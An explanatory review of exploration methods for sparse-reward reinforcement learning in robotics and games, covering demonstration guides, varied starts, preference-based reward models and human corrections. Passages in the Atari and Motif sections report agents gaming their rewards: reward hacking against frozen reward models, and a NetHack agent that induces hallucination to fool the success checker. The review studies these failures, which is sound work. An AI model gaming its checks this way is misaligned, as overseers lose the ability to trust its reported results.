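| Grasping any object | 20 demonstrations | 0 | 91 | 89 |
| Grasping a specified object | 20 demonstrations | 29 | 54 | 53 |

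The guide helped most when recordings were scarce. In the medium maze, its advantage disappeared with a million recorded steps, and on the door task the guided agent did worse. Even a weak guide could be very useful. The policy cloned from 20 demonstrations grasped an object 19% of the time, while the agent it guided reached 91%.

On the grasping tasks, random handovers led to about the same final success as gradual ones, though the agent learned more slowly at first. Uchendu and colleagues suggest that reaching good states matters more than the order in which the agent practises from them. The maze results support this less well, because gradual handovers did much better there when data were limited.

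A bad guide can make learning slower than it would be with random exploration. In a small maze, for example, a guide that stands still wastes the learner's time until the handover is complete. *Vision-Language-Action Jump-Starting for Reinforcement Learning Robotic Agents* (2026) makes the learner depend less on the guide's exact actions. Its guide is a large pretrained model that turns images and instructions into robot movements. The learner uses the model's proposals as rough hints about direction, and the program switches the model off permanently as rewards improve. The resulting policy worked on a real robot arm without further training.

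### Can varied starts replace demonstrations?

Starting points do not have to come from an expert. Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning*, generate them automatically for a simulated robot arm. A person specifies which object to move, where it should go and the area in which the robot works. A program then produces four kinds of starting state:

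- The object is on the table and the gripper is somewhere in the work area.
- The gripper is next to the object, in one of many positions for touching or grasping it.
- The gripper is holding the object in the air.
- The object is at or near its goal, such as a peg partly inside a hole, with the gripper close by.

Each attempt started from one of these states, chosen at random, without a curriculum. The agent still learned backwards, first succeeding from states near the goal and later from the whole work area. This required a very large number of parallel simulations. With fewer, the agent made progress from states near the goal but struggled with the full task.

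Yin and colleagues tested their method on six tasks, including screwing a leg into a table and inserting a drawer. It reached high success rates even when the object's initial position varied widely. Three comparison methods, each given 100 successful demonstrations, made only some progress when the object always started in nearly the same place, and struggled when its position varied more.

They then trained a camera-based policy on 80,000 successful simulated attempts and ran it on a real arm. It inserted a peg in 35 of 41 attempts, screwed in a table leg in 31 of 55, and inserted a drawer in 8 of 52. A policy cloned from 100 real demonstrations succeeded about 2% of the time on each task, but it had far less data. The robot could retry after mistakes, and it inserted the peg on its first try only 22% of the time.

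The agent also earned small rewards for moving the gripper towards the object and the object towards its goal, so these results are not a pure test of sparse rewards. Yin and colleagues argue that the varied starts mattered more than these rewards. *Dex-One2Many* (2026), which learns from a single human video, needed both. On a sweeping task, removing the starts from intermediate stages cut success from over 90% to about 16%, and removing the rewards for intermediate progress cut it to zero.

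*Combining Constrained Sampling and Reinforcement Learning for Manipulation* (Toussaint, Braun and colleagues, 2026) gives stronger evidence for the sparse-reward case. It uses the physics of contact and balance to generate states in which a robot could hold or support an object. In one task, a robot arm has to move a ball to a given position, using any part of its body to hold it. With a sparse reward and no demonstrations, the agent succeeded 0.7% of the time when training started from randomly dropped objects. Starting from the generated states raised this to 47%, with large differences between runs. Choosing starting states between the initial position and the goal, beginning with those close to the goal, raised it to 93%.

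Varied starts can replace demonstrations on some difficult tasks, but it is less clear that they are better. Yin and colleagues compared their method only with methods that used PPO, a learning algorithm that learns only from fresh experience. Choi and colleagues found that their curriculum failed completely with PPO but succeeded with off-policy algorithms, given a single demonstration. Neither group tested the other's method.

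Generating starting states automatically also relies on human knowledge, because someone has to work out which intermediate states are useful and how to produce them. Yin and colleagues' program depends on finding good grasps, which is harder for objects with complicated shapes. Yin and colleagues leave robot hands and two-armed tasks to future work. Toussaint and colleagues' approach also works with a simulated robot hand, which moved a cube to the required position and orientation in about 97% of attempts.

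## How can judgements about which outcome is better direct exploration?

Starting an agent near the goal requires either a recording of an expert or a program that generates useful states. Sometimes nobody can supply either, but people can still tell which of two failed attempts came closer. For example, someone who can't control a robot arm can see that a gripper on the microwave door is nearer to opening it than one in mid-air.

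These judgements are useful when rewards are rare because they distinguish between failures. In the twenty-room building, a walk that goes wrong in room 3 and one that goes wrong in room 15 both earn 0. A person who knows the route would prefer the second, which encourages the agent to repeat that walk's first 14 choices.

Researchers use such comparisons in two main ways, and the choice between them matters most when people's judgements are wrong. Some train a *reward model*, a learned function that predicts these judgements, and have the agent maximise its output. Others use the comparisons only to choose where the agent explores, and train the policy without them.

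### Turning comparisons into scores

Both approaches usually start from the *Bradley–Terry model*, which dates from 1952. It gives each outcome a score r and assumes that

chance of preferring A to B = exp(r_A) / [exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)].

If the scores are equal, the chance is 50%. If A's score is higher by 1, the chance is 73%, and if it is higher by 3, the chance is 95%.

Suppose people prefer B to A in three comparisons out of four, and C to B in three out of four. The best-fitting scores put B above A by ln 3, or about 1.1, and C above B by the same amount. C is then about 2.2 above A, so the model predicts that people would prefer C to A nine times out of ten, even though nobody has compared them.

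In practice, a neural network computes the score from what the agent observes. Training adjusts the network to make the answers people gave as likely as possible. The network can then score outcomes that nobody has judged. When people compare video clips instead of single states, a clip's score is the sum of the predicted rewards for its steps.

Comparisons can also come from other kinds of guidance. Later states in a successful demonstration are usually nearer the goal than earlier ones, so a recording with 100 states provides 4,950 comparisons without extra human effort. A person who takes control from a robot also shows that they prefer their own action to the robot's.

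### Replacing the game score

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) trained agents to play nine Atari games without access to the score. Each agent first imitated an expert's recorded games, using the DQfD algorithm. An annotator then compared pairs of clips from the agent's play, each about 1.7 seconds long, and a reward model learned to predict rewards from these comparisons. The agent trained on the predicted rewards for 100,000 steps before the annotator compared new clips, and this cycle repeated 500 times.

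A program simulated most of the labels by selecting whichever clip had earned more points, which let the researchers run many experiments. They ran others with human contractors who had no background in reinforcement learning. The full schedule used 6,800 comparisons, or about nine hours of work at the researchers' estimate of 750 an hour, and covered less than 1% of the agent's experience.

With simulated labels and no demonstrations, the agent made no progress in *Montezuma's Revenge* or *Private Eye*, two games that are hard to explore. An annotator can only compare what the agent has done, so if every clip shows a character wandering around the first room, the comparisons reveal little about the rest of the game. The simulated annotator also had to judge most pairs equally good, because neither clip had earned any points.

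Demonstrations helped greatly in these two games and in *Hero* and *Q\*bert*. In *Q\*bert*, an agent with demonstrations and about 1,100 comparisons did better than one with 6,800 comparisons alone. Even 20% of the demonstrations, typically a single playthrough, made a significant difference. On the three games that were hardest to explore, adding automatically generated comparisons also helped. These paired clips of the agent's early play with clips of the expert's and marked the expert's as better. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent trained with these extra comparisons scored about 3,000 points, roughly two-thirds of what DQfD earns when it has access to the score.

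With only about 1,000 preferences, the agent beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games. In the racing game *Enduro*, where the expert played poorly, every trained agent did better than the expert, and the demonstrations hurt the agent's performance. Ibarz and colleagues tried fading out the imitation penalty during training, which improved performance in *Enduro* but worsened it in *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*.

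### When human encouragement becomes a trap

In games with rare rewards, people can recognise progress before any points appear, which could give them an advantage over the simulated annotator. The contractors tended to prefer clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction. But these preferences created what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", which trapped the agent in repetitive and fruitless behaviour.

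Suppose annotators like to see the character walk towards a ladder, so the reward model gives 0.1 for each step spent beside it. An agent that stands there for 200 steps collects 20 and may never climb. The annotators meant that the ladder was a good place to go next, but the reward model rewards the agent for staying there.

Human labels worked about as well as simulated ones in most games and better in one, but clearly worse in *Montezuma's Revenge*, *Breakout* and *Pong*. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the contractors marked down clips in which the character died, although the game doesn't deduct points for dying, and the agent became passive. In *Breakout* and *Pong*, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. The contractors also got 5% to 10% of their labels wrong, which did little harm in most games but significant harm in *Montezuma's Revenge*.

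Even a reward model that has trained a good agent can mislead a new one. Ibarz and colleagues took the reward models from their most successful runs, froze them, and trained new agents from scratch. In *Hero*, *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*, the new agents did much worse than agents trained with continuing feedback. Their predicted reward rose during training while their real score fell, because they had found behaviour that the reward model gave high reward but that earned few points. This is known as *reward hacking*.

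Continuing feedback prevents this because the annotator soon sees clips of the new behaviour and marks it down. With live labels, Ibarz and colleagues saw scores drop temporarily as the predicted reward rose, but no lasting reward hacking. People therefore need to keep checking a reward model learned from comparisons as the agent reaches new parts of the task, where the model has the fewest labels.

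### Exploring where reward models disagree

An agent can look for the situations in which it needs more feedback. Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, train three reward models on the same comparisons, with different random starting weights and different random batches. The models tend to agree about situations like those in the comparisons and to disagree elsewhere. Their method, RUNE, gives the agent

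average predicted reward + β × standard deviation of the three predictions.

RUNE adds a bonus to the predicted reward when its reward models disagree. If the models predict 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 for one action and 0.5 each for another, the averages are equal, but only the first action earns a bonus. The bonus's weight, β, starts at 0.05 and shrinks by a fixed percentage at every step, so the agent gradually concentrates on the predicted reward. Unlike a novelty bonus, RUNE's bonus favours states whose value is still uncertain given the feedback so far. After the agent visits these states, the annotator can compare clips of them.

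Liang and colleagues tested RUNE on simulated robot-arm tasks. A program provided all the labels by comparing clips using the task's built-in reward. RUNE learned faster than three methods that rewarded novelty. The table shows final success rates in per cent, averaged over five runs, for some of the tasks.

| Task | Comparisons | Without the bonus | With the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | 5,000 | 94 | 99 |
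| Sweep an object into a hole | 10,000 | 80 | 100 |
| Sweep an object into a hole | 5,000 | 80 | 90 |
| Unlock a door | 2,500 | 64 | 80 |
| Close a door | 500 | 80 | 100 |
| Press a button | 10,000 | 35 | 51 |

The differences are all in the same direction, but some are uncertain. For closing the door, the 80% average has a standard deviation of 40 percentage points, which is what four perfect runs and one complete failure would produce. The built-in rewards also give partial credit for progress, so the simulated annotator could rank almost any two clips. The results therefore provide little evidence about tasks where most clips look equally useless to the annotator.

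### A language model as the judge

People get tired and cost money, so researchers have also asked language models to make the comparisons. *Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) did this for NetHack, a game in which the player explores a randomly generated dungeon, fights monsters and collects items. On 10% to 20% of screens, the game displays a short message such as "The door opens."

The researchers collected messages that appeared while an ordinary reinforcement learning agent played. They showed pairs of these messages to Llama 2, a language model from Meta, and asked it to choose the better sign of progress or decline to choose. A reward model learned to predict Llama 2's answers, and a new agent then trained on the reward model's output, sometimes combined with the task's own reward. No person labelled the pairs, though Llama 2 had learned from human writing and human preferences.

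Klissarov and colleagues adjusted the trained reward model's output before using it. They set low rewards to zero to remove some noise, and reduced the reward for a message each time it reappeared in an episode. Without the second change, an agent could repeat one favourable event indefinitely, like the character beside the ladder.

Two tasks gave a reward only for reaching the third or fourth level of the dungeon. Agents trained on the task reward alone never succeeded at either, and neither did agents with a well-known novelty bonus. Motif made significant progress on both. On the easier task of reaching the second level, Motif agents learned faster than agents with the novelty bonus but ended up with a lower success rate. An agent trained only on the language model's preferences achieved a higher game score than one trained on the score.

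Klissarov and colleagues suggest that Motif helps partly because it rewards events that tend to lead to discoveries. For example, Motif rewards an agent for opening a door, while a novelty bonus rewards it for seeing the new room and leaves it to work out that opening the door made this possible. Llama 2's general knowledge was enough for good results even when the prompt contained no advice about NetHack, although a sentence of advice improved them considerably. Larger versions of Llama 2 also produced more successful agents.

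The most difficult task was to find the Oracle, a character who lives deep in the dungeon. At the time, no method had made meaningful progress on it without human demonstrations. Motif, combined with the task reward, succeeded about 30% of the time, but its agent almost never left the first level. It had learned to

1. survive for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mould, a particular kind of monster,
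2. kill the mould and eat it, which makes the character hallucinate, and
3. stay near another monster without attacking, until the hallucination made that monster look like the Oracle.

The program that checked for success then counted the task as complete. An agent trained only on the task reward never found this trick, and one trained only on Motif's reward played much as a careful person would, killing monsters and staying alive. Klissarov and colleagues call this "misalignment by composition", because two rewards that were harmless separately produced unwanted behaviour together. Better exploration can lead an agent to mistakes in a reward as well as to solutions. Here, the agent probably learned from Motif's reward to survive long enough to discover a flaw in the task reward, then exploited the flaw because doing so earned the task reward.

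A slightly reworded prompt with nearly the same meaning avoided the problem, and the agent learned to go down through the dungeon and look for the real Oracle. Motif also made progress when hallucinated Oracles did not count, though its success rate was lower.

Motif's reward model was fixed before the agent started to learn, so nobody could correct it along the way. Ji and Chen (2025) report in *Pref-GUIDE* that later work has continued to use large pretrained models to label preferences.

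### Choosing only where to explore

Torne and colleagues observe that a reward both defines success and steers the agent towards it. Their method, Human Guided Exploration (HuGE), uses human judgements only for steering. The goal is a particular state, such as a kitchen with the microwave open, and people judge only which of two states is closer to it.

A network learns a distance d(s) from each state s to the goal, and a smaller distance always means closer. (The paper's own formulas switch sign between training this network and using it.) The Bradley–Terry model then becomes

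chance of judging s₁ closer than s₂ = exp(−d(s₁)) / [exp(−d(s₁)) + exp(−d(s₂))].

HuGE repeats the following steps:

1. People compare some pairs of states that the agent has visited, and the distance network learns from their answers.
2. The algorithm picks one visited state to return to, with probability proportional to exp(−α d(s)).
3. The agent uses its current policy to travel towards that state, and stops when it arrives, gets stuck or runs out of time.
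4. It takes random actions from there, which may lead to new states.
5. The policy learns from everything the agent has done so far.

The number α sets how strongly the learned distances affect which state the agent returns to. Suppose the agent has visited three states with distances of 1, 2 and 4. With α = 1, it returns to them with probabilities of 71%, 26% and 4%. With α = 3, it picks the nearest 95% of the time. With α = 0, the judgements have no effect and it picks all three equally often.

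The last step trains the policy on the agent's own trajectories, without using any judgements. If the agent went from the door to the sink and then to the oven, each action along the way becomes an example of how to reach the sink or the oven from where the agent was. The policy learns to predict the action from the current state and the state the agent later reached. This is behavioural cloning with the agent as its own demonstrator. As in Nair and colleagues' block stacking, a failed attempt counts as a success at reaching somewhere else. Once the agent has happened to reach the goal, the same training teaches it to get there deliberately.

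In the twenty-room building, a person who knew the route could use HuGE to guide the agent forward from the entrance, much as a backward curriculum works back from the treasure. The agent would keep returning to the furthest correct room and trying doors at random, so it would again need about 80 attempts. Because the agent makes its own way back to that room, HuGE doesn't need a simulator that can restore saved states, but it does need a policy that can return there reliably.

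### What HuGE achieved

Torne and colleagues tested HuGE on six simulated tasks. A program provided the labels, using hand-written distances to the goal. The table shows the agents' final distance from the goal, averaged over four runs. Units differ between tasks, so the numbers are comparable only within a row.

| Task | HuGE | Maximising a reward model | Learning from its own attempts, no guidance |
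|---|---|---|---|
| Walk through four rooms | 0.02 | 0.48 | 1.15 |
| Large maze | 0.8 | 18.5 | 29.6 |
| Push a puck around walls | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.85 |
| Open three things in a kitchen | 0.67 | 3.43 | 11.72 |
| Stack three blocks | 0.0 | 6.5 | 4.1 |
| Build a small castle | 0.36 | 12.54 | 12.87 |

HuGE did about as well as a version that was always given the best state to return to. However, the table does not isolate the effect of keeping judgements out of the policy's training, because the agent in the middle column also used a different learning algorithm, PPO, which may have caused part of the gap.

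For the kitchen task, the researchers also collected labels from 109 volunteers in 13 countries, who were acquaintances of people on the project and needed no expertise. Most spent less than two minutes on about 30 comparisons, whenever it suited them. Together they gave 2,678 labels, which took roughly three hours of human time. The agent learned better from these than from the simulated labels. It also did better than with 1,670 labels from four people, which suggests that mixing many people's opinions did no harm, although the larger group also provided 60% more labels.

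Two further experiments used a real robot arm with a camera, and one person provided all the labels. To save time, Torne and colleagues first trained the policy and the distance network on five imperfect demonstrations. The robot learned to pick up and place an object with about 130 labels over 20 to 30 hours (the paper gives both figures), and to draw the letter U with 150 labels over six hours. Each evaluation during training used only five attempts. Comparisons can be easier to provide than a reward function, as in the drawing task, where a person can easily see which of two drawings looks more like a U but would struggle to write a formula for a good one.

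Learning a distance also let HuGE use about half as many labels in the four-room task as an earlier method, in which people pick the best state directly and the agent explores only from that state until they pick again. HuGE needed fewer because its distance network could rate new states without human input. Collecting five comparisons at a time worked as well as collecting 100, but collecting one at a time worked much worse.

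### Does wrong feedback only slow learning?

Torne and colleagues argue that incorrect judgements make HuGE explore less efficiently but do not change what the policy finally learns. They tested this in the four-room task by adding random noise to the distances the simulated annotator used. The agent needed more steps as the noise increased, but it still learned to reach the goal. In one test, the noise was so large that the learned distance had three low points, only one of which was the goal. An agent maximising a reward model could have settled at one of the other two. HuGE explored around all three and learned to reach each one.

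Missing feedback had a similar effect. When the researchers stopped training the distance network after the agent had entered the second room, the agent still reached the goal, but more slowly. It also succeeded, but much more slowly, when the annotator answered only if one state was clearly closer to the goal.

These results support half of the claim. The policy never learns from wrong judgements that the wrong place is the goal, because the judgements aren't used to train it. But whether the agent reaches the right place depends on the kind of mistake. If random answers make people wrong a quarter of the time, the fitted distances for two states differ by only ln 3. With α = 1, the agent then returns to the better state three times as often as to the worse one. More noise makes the distances more equal, so the agent spreads its search more evenly.

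Consistent mistakes have the opposite effect. Suppose everyone thinks a dead end is closer to the goal than the only doorway that leads there, perhaps because only a wall separates the dead end from the goal. Each additional answer pushes the fitted distances further apart. If they differ by 10, an agent with α = 1 visits the doorway once for every 22,000 visits to the dead end, and an agent with α = 2 visits it once for every 485 million. The agent can still learn to reach the goal in principle, but this may take impractically long, as it does with random guessing in the twenty-room building.

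Torne and colleagues' noise tests covered random mistakes but not consistent ones. The test task was also small enough to solve without guidance, since an agent that explored evenly in all directions came close to the goal too. In a large world, an agent that falls back on undirected search may never reach the goal. A low α protects against consistent mistakes but makes less use of correct judgements. With α = 0.1, the agent in the last example would visit the doorway once for every 2.7 visits to the dead end.

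### Staying close to the preferred attempts

HuGE does not use preferences to train the policy. LOPE, the method introduced in *Preference-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Exploration* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), uses them to update the policy directly, without training a reward model. It compares whole rollouts and keeps the best eight. After each round of practice, it makes two small updates to the policy. The first increases the task reward, as usual, and the second moves the states the agent visits closer to those in the eight preferred rollouts.

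The second update needs a measure of how far apart two rollouts are. LOPE uses the *maximum mean discrepancy*,

similarity within the first rollout + similarity within the second − 2 × similarity between the two,

where each term is the average similarity of two states drawn at random. Suppose two states have a similarity of 1 if they are in the same room and 0 otherwise. One rollout spends half its time in room 1 and half in room 2, and the other splits its time between rooms 2 and 3. The similarity within each rollout is 0.5 and the similarity between them is 0.25, so the distance is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5. For identical rollouts it would be 0, and for rollouts with no room in common it would be 1.

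In practice, LOPE treats nearby states as partly similar, so the distance falls as the agent gets closer to the preferred states, even before it reaches any of them. A KL divergence would be infinite when the preferred rollouts visit states that the agent never reaches, and would not indicate which way to move.

Wang and colleagues tested LOPE on four simulated tasks with sparse rewards: fetching a key to open a door and reach a treasure, getting two kinds of robot to run past a certain distance, and walking a four-legged robot through a maze. Over ten runs of each task, LOPE learned faster than every method they compared it with. In the maze, PEBBLE, the reward-model method that RUNE builds on, never earned a reward. In the treasure task, LOPE never found the treasure without the preference update, and found it but learned slowly without the task-reward update.

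The researchers wrote rules to compare rollouts instead of recruiting annotators. The rules preferred rollouts that passed certain milestones, such as picking up the key or reaching a corner of the maze, in fewer steps. Several of the comparison methods had no milestone information, so their failure mainly shows how much the milestones helped. A person might also struggle to provide this much feedback. In the maze, the agent made 30 attempts per round, and comparing each with the eight best would take 240 judgements, although the number falls as training goes on.

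The paper also proves a lower bound on how much each round improves the policy, assuming that the behaviour in the preferred rollouts beats the current policy's expected future reward by at least Δ in every state. The bound contains a gain of Δ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, minus penalties proportional to 1/(1 − γ)². When γ is 0.99, Δ is multiplied by 100 and the penalties by 10,000, so the bound guarantees an improvement only when the policy is already extremely close to the preferred behaviour.

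Wrong preferences harm LOPE more directly than HuGE, because LOPE's policy moves towards whatever rollouts the annotator chose. When Wang and colleagues mislabelled 10%, 20% or 30% of the preferred rollouts in the treasure task, LOPE did worse than with correct labels.

### When people disagree with each other and with themselves

Real feedback varies in quality from person to person and from minute to minute. Ji and Chen studied this variation and asked how best to keep training an agent after the person has left. They used recordings from an earlier experiment, in which 50 people watched an agent learn and continuously rated it between −1 and 1, and collected no new ratings for their own agents. Each person rated the agent for five minutes on a bowling game and for ten minutes each on finding treasure and playing hide-and-seek.

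Nearly identical behaviour could receive very different ratings at different times, especially in the two longer tasks. Ji and Chen think people reward an agent for trying things at first and later expect it to pursue the goal. Suppose someone rates wandering at 0.5 and approaching the treasure at 0.8 in the first minute, but lowers these ratings to −0.2 and 0.3 by the eighth minute. A model trained on the raw ratings would learn that early wandering was better than a late approach, even though the person preferred approaching at both times.

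Pref-GUIDE compares ratings only within short windows of ten consecutive clips, which cover about five seconds of play and give 45 pairs. Ratings that differ by less than 5% of the scale count as a tie. A reward model learns from these pairs using the Bradley–Terry formula. Removing either the windows or the ties made the agents perform worse.

Ji and Chen first looked at the 15 people who had scored highest on a set of cognitive tests, whose feedback had trained better agents in the earlier experiment. With their ratings, Pref-GUIDE clearly beat a model trained on raw ratings in all three tasks. With ratings from all 50 people, it did slightly worse than the raw-ratings model at finding treasure, so comparisons alone did not make up for unreliable raters.

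A second version adds voting. It trains a separate reward model for each person and uses all 50 models to label every pair of clips. If 40 of them score the first clip higher, the label becomes 0.8 instead of 1, so the final reward model also learns how much people agree. This version did about equally well with the top 15 people and with all 50. In the two harder tasks, it beat a reward that experts had designed by hand to give credit for progress. Training one model on everyone's pooled comparisons worked well for bowling but less well than voting on the harder tasks.

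The 15 people with the lowest test scores made up 30% of the group, and their models supplied 29% to 30% of the winning votes. Those models' votes matched the majority almost as often as everyone else's, which suggests that much of these people's unreliability came from errors that others did not share. Voting removes such errors, but it would not have helped Ibarz and colleagues' agent in *Montezuma's Revenge* if most annotators had wanted to keep the character alive.

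## What does a person add by correcting a robot during training?

By intervening, a person can rescue an attempt while the robot is still making it, whereas someone comparing clips judges finished attempts.

A person's corrections teach a robot about the situations where it still makes mistakes. Suppose an agent in the twenty-room building picks the right door with probability 0.8, and someone who knows the route stops it whenever it reaches for a wrong one. That person steps in about four times per walk, and every walk ends at the treasure instead of one in 87. A full demonstration would also end there, but about 16 of its 20 choices would repeat what the agent already does. On a real robot, corrections also cover situations that a skilled demonstrator never gets into, such as a plug jammed halfway into a socket.

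### The loop behind most current work

Most recent methods build on HIL-SERL or compare themselves with it. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, added live corrections to SERL, the earlier software package based on RLPD. All the training happens on the real robot:

1. An operator steers the robot to collect about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of anything else, which takes around five minutes. A network learns to tell them apart and then supplies the sparse reward.
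2. The operator records 20 to 30 demonstrations, which go into a demonstration buffer.
3. The robot practises. When it gets stuck or heads for trouble, the operator takes over with a 3D mouse.
4. Steps under human control go into both the demonstration buffer and a second buffer for practice. The robot's own steps go only into the second.
5. The algorithm draws half of each training batch from each buffer, as RLPD does.

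At first the operator intervenes often and at length, then more briefly, and hardly at all by the end. Luo and colleagues found that the robot improved faster when the operator made specific corrections and otherwise let it explore. They warn against repeatedly steering the robot all the way to success, because early in training this inflates the Q-values and makes learning unstable.

They tested the system on 12 tasks, with 100 trials each. The table shows some of the success rates in per cent. The imitation policies trained on the same number of practice episodes as the system and a similar number of corrections, except on the Jenga task, where they trained on 50 demonstrations.

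| Task | Hours of training | Imitation | HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a memory card | 1.5 | 29 | 100 |
| Pick up and insert a USB plug | 2.5 | 26 | 100 |
| Clip a cable into place | 1.25 | 95 | 100 |
| Fit a car dashboard panel with two arms | 2 | 41 | 100 |
| Fit a timing belt with two arms | 6 | 2 | 100 |
| Whip a block out of a Jenga tower | 1.25 | 8 | 100 |
| Average of all 12 tasks | | 49.7 | 100 |

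After a hundred successes in a row, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%. The trained robots were also faster, averaging 5.4 seconds per attempt compared with 9.6 for imitation.

Luo and colleagues also trained the robot without corrections on three of the tasks. Even with 200 demonstrations, it inserted the memory card only 48% of the time and never fitted the dashboard panel. It flipped an object in a pan every time, so it didn't need corrections for that task. With neither demonstrations nor corrections, it failed at all three.

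### Copying the correction

The simplest way to use a correction is to treat it as another demonstration. HG-DAgger, a method from 2018, adds each correction to the recorded demonstrations and trains the policy to imitate all of them. It produced most of the imitation results in the table. Its policies continued to need corrections, and their success rates did not rise steadily.

HIL-SERL stores the operator's corrections as experience and learns from the reward how good those actions were. It can therefore learn that a correction was slow or clumsy, which a policy trained only to imitate cannot do. But it does not directly use the operator's objection to the action the robot proposed at the moment of the takeover. The robot never carries out that action, so the buffers contain no outcome for it.

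### Preferring the person's choice

Mo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OHP-RL*, treat an intervention as a preference for the person's action over the robot's. Their method records both actions. Alongside ordinary reinforcement learning, it trains the policy to reduce

β(s) × (distance from the policy's action to the person's − distance from the policy's action to the rejected one).

The *gate* β(s) is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the preference counts in state s. A network learns it. In states where the person intervened, the network's target is

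1 / (1 + exp(−[Q(s, person's action) − Q(s, policy's current action)])).

The target is 0 in states where the robot acted alone. In states where the person intervened, it is 0.62 if the person's action has a Q-value of 0.8 and the policy's action has a Q-value of 0.3. It falls to 0.5 when the two actions are equally good, and to 0.38 when the policy's action is better by 0.5. With a reward of 1 for success, accurate Q-values differ by at most 1, so the target in states where the person intervened lies between 0.27 and 0.73.

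Mo and colleagues trained a robot arm to press a bell from above, push a ball and move a sandbag, rewarding it only for success. OHP-RL succeeded 100%, 70% and 68% of the time on these tasks, respectively. HIL-SERL succeeded 98%, 36% and 16% of the time, and HG-DAgger 64%, 26% and 12%. The paper does not give the number of test trials.

On the bell task, they also tried simpler gates. With β fixed at 0.5, success fell to 76%. With a target of 0.5 where the person had intervened and 0 elsewhere, success returned to 100%, but the robot took 3.0 seconds instead of 2.4. So most of the gain in success came from weakening the preference where the robot could manage alone, and comparing Q-values mainly made the robot faster. This was the easiest task, and the comparison may matter more on harder ones.

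The same preference can train the Q-function instead of the policy. Gong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Residual Policy Learning for Real-World Mobile Manipulation with Sparse Human Guidance*, add the penalty

log(1 + exp[Q(s, robot's action) − Q(s, person's action)]),

which is the Bradley–Terry loss with Q-values as the scores. They used it on a wheeled robot with an arm, in 20 trials per task. It raised success from 85% to 95% at placing an object and from 85% to 90% at sweeping up litter, which amounts to three more successes in 40 trials. Learning separate adjustments for the wheels and the arm had helped much more, raising success from 60% and 40% to 85% on both tasks.

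### Marking out good actions nearby

A preference ranks two actions but doesn't give the value of either, so the Q-function can still undervalue both. *ReF-HIL* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which comes from a different group than HIL-SERL, uses human data to set a minimum value for the person's action and to define a region around it.

Their method trains a separate policy and Q-function, mainly on successful human data. For each state, these provide a *reference action*, which is roughly what a person would do, and an estimate of its value. The main Q-function then has two parts:

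Q(s, a) = value of the reference action + advantage of a over the reference action.

Human data shape it in three ways:

- In states from successful human data, the method penalises the first part for falling below the separate estimate, but not for rising above it.
- When a person intervenes, the method lowers the advantage of up to ten actions that the robot took just before, until they rank below the reference action.
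- A learned "fence" encloses the actions that resemble what people did in similar states. Outside it, the method replaces the learned advantage with −(c + squared distance from the reference action), where c is a small margin.

Suppose the reference action is worth 0.6 and c is 0.05. An action outside the fence, at a distance of 0.5, gets a value of 0.6 − 0.05 − 0.25 = 0.3, regardless of the network's own estimate. This prevents the overestimates of untried actions that can mislead Q-learning, and it steers the policy back towards the reference. An action inside the fence with a learned advantage of 0.1 gets 0.7, so the policy can choose it over the person's action without any penalty for the difference.

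The group tested the method on a real arm, starting from 20 demonstrations per task. The table shows success rates in per cent over 60 test episodes.

| Task | HG-DAgger | HIL-SERL | ReF-HIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push a T-shaped block into place | 87 | 17 | 100 |
| Unscrew a bottle cap | 77 | 2 | 100 |
| Fit a gear | 38 | 7 | 95 |
| Pick up and insert a plug | 5 | 0 | 92 |
| Route two cables | 5 | 0 | 95 |

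ReF-HIL first reached 90% success after 18 to 63 minutes of practice, depending on the task. The 60 episodes measure how reliable the final policies were, but provide little evidence of how often a new training run would go as well.

On the cable task, success fell from 95% to 47% without the first two uses of human data, and to 77% without the fence. In a separate pair of training runs, adding an imitation penalty inside the fence cut success from 90% to 45%. But on the gear task, the robot did better without the fence, succeeding every time and in about half as many steps. Luo and colleagues suggest that a fence can hold the policy back when a task needs only small adjustments, especially if the corrections are inconsistent.

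### When corrections are poor or inconsistent

Operators are better at some parts of a task than others. In *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025) analysed 20 demonstrations of hanging a decorative knot on a hook. People picked up the knot with similar movements, but their movements varied widely in the stages that needed precision.

Their method, SiLRI, copies people closely where they are consistent and relies more on Q-values where they are not. It fits a bell curve to the human actions in each state and sets a limit on the policy:

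squared distance from the average human action ≤ 6σ(s) + 0.1,

where σ(s) is the standard deviation of the human actions. If σ is 0.05, the limit is 0.4, and if σ is 0.3, it is 1.9. To enforce the limit, the policy minimises

[−Q(s, a) + λ(s) × squared distance] / (1 + λ(s)).

The weight λ(s), a *Lagrange multiplier*, grows in states where the policy exceeds the limit and shrinks towards zero in other states. When a robot learned to open a cabinet, the average weight rose above 1 at first and later settled at about 0.3, which makes imitation 23% of the objective.

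Zhao and colleagues trained robots on eight tasks, for 40 to 65 minutes each. They report that SiLRI needed at most half as long as HIL-SERL to reach 90% success. They then tested the final policies on four of the tasks. The table shows successes out of 15 trials.

| Task | HG-DAgger | HIL-SERL | SiLRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close a bin | 14 | 14 | 15 |
| Push a T-shaped block into place | 8 | 4 | 10 |
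| Hang the knot | 8 | 0 | 15 |
| Pick up a spoon | 13 | 7 | 13 |

With so few trials, only the larger differences are informative. The difference between SiLRI and HG-DAgger was clearer when the researchers moved the objects during the attempt. SiLRI then succeeded in 41 of 60 trials across the four tasks, compared with 13 for HG-DAgger and 12 for HIL-SERL.

HIL-SERL's success rate ranges from 0% to 100% across papers. Zhao and colleagues point out that their objects moved by up to 30 cm in each direction with unrestricted rotation, while earlier work used less than 10 cm. A larger space takes longer to explore, and their training runs were shorter than most of HIL-SERL's original ones. A low score for HIL-SERL in another paper's comparison may therefore mean only that it needed more training time or tighter limits on movement.

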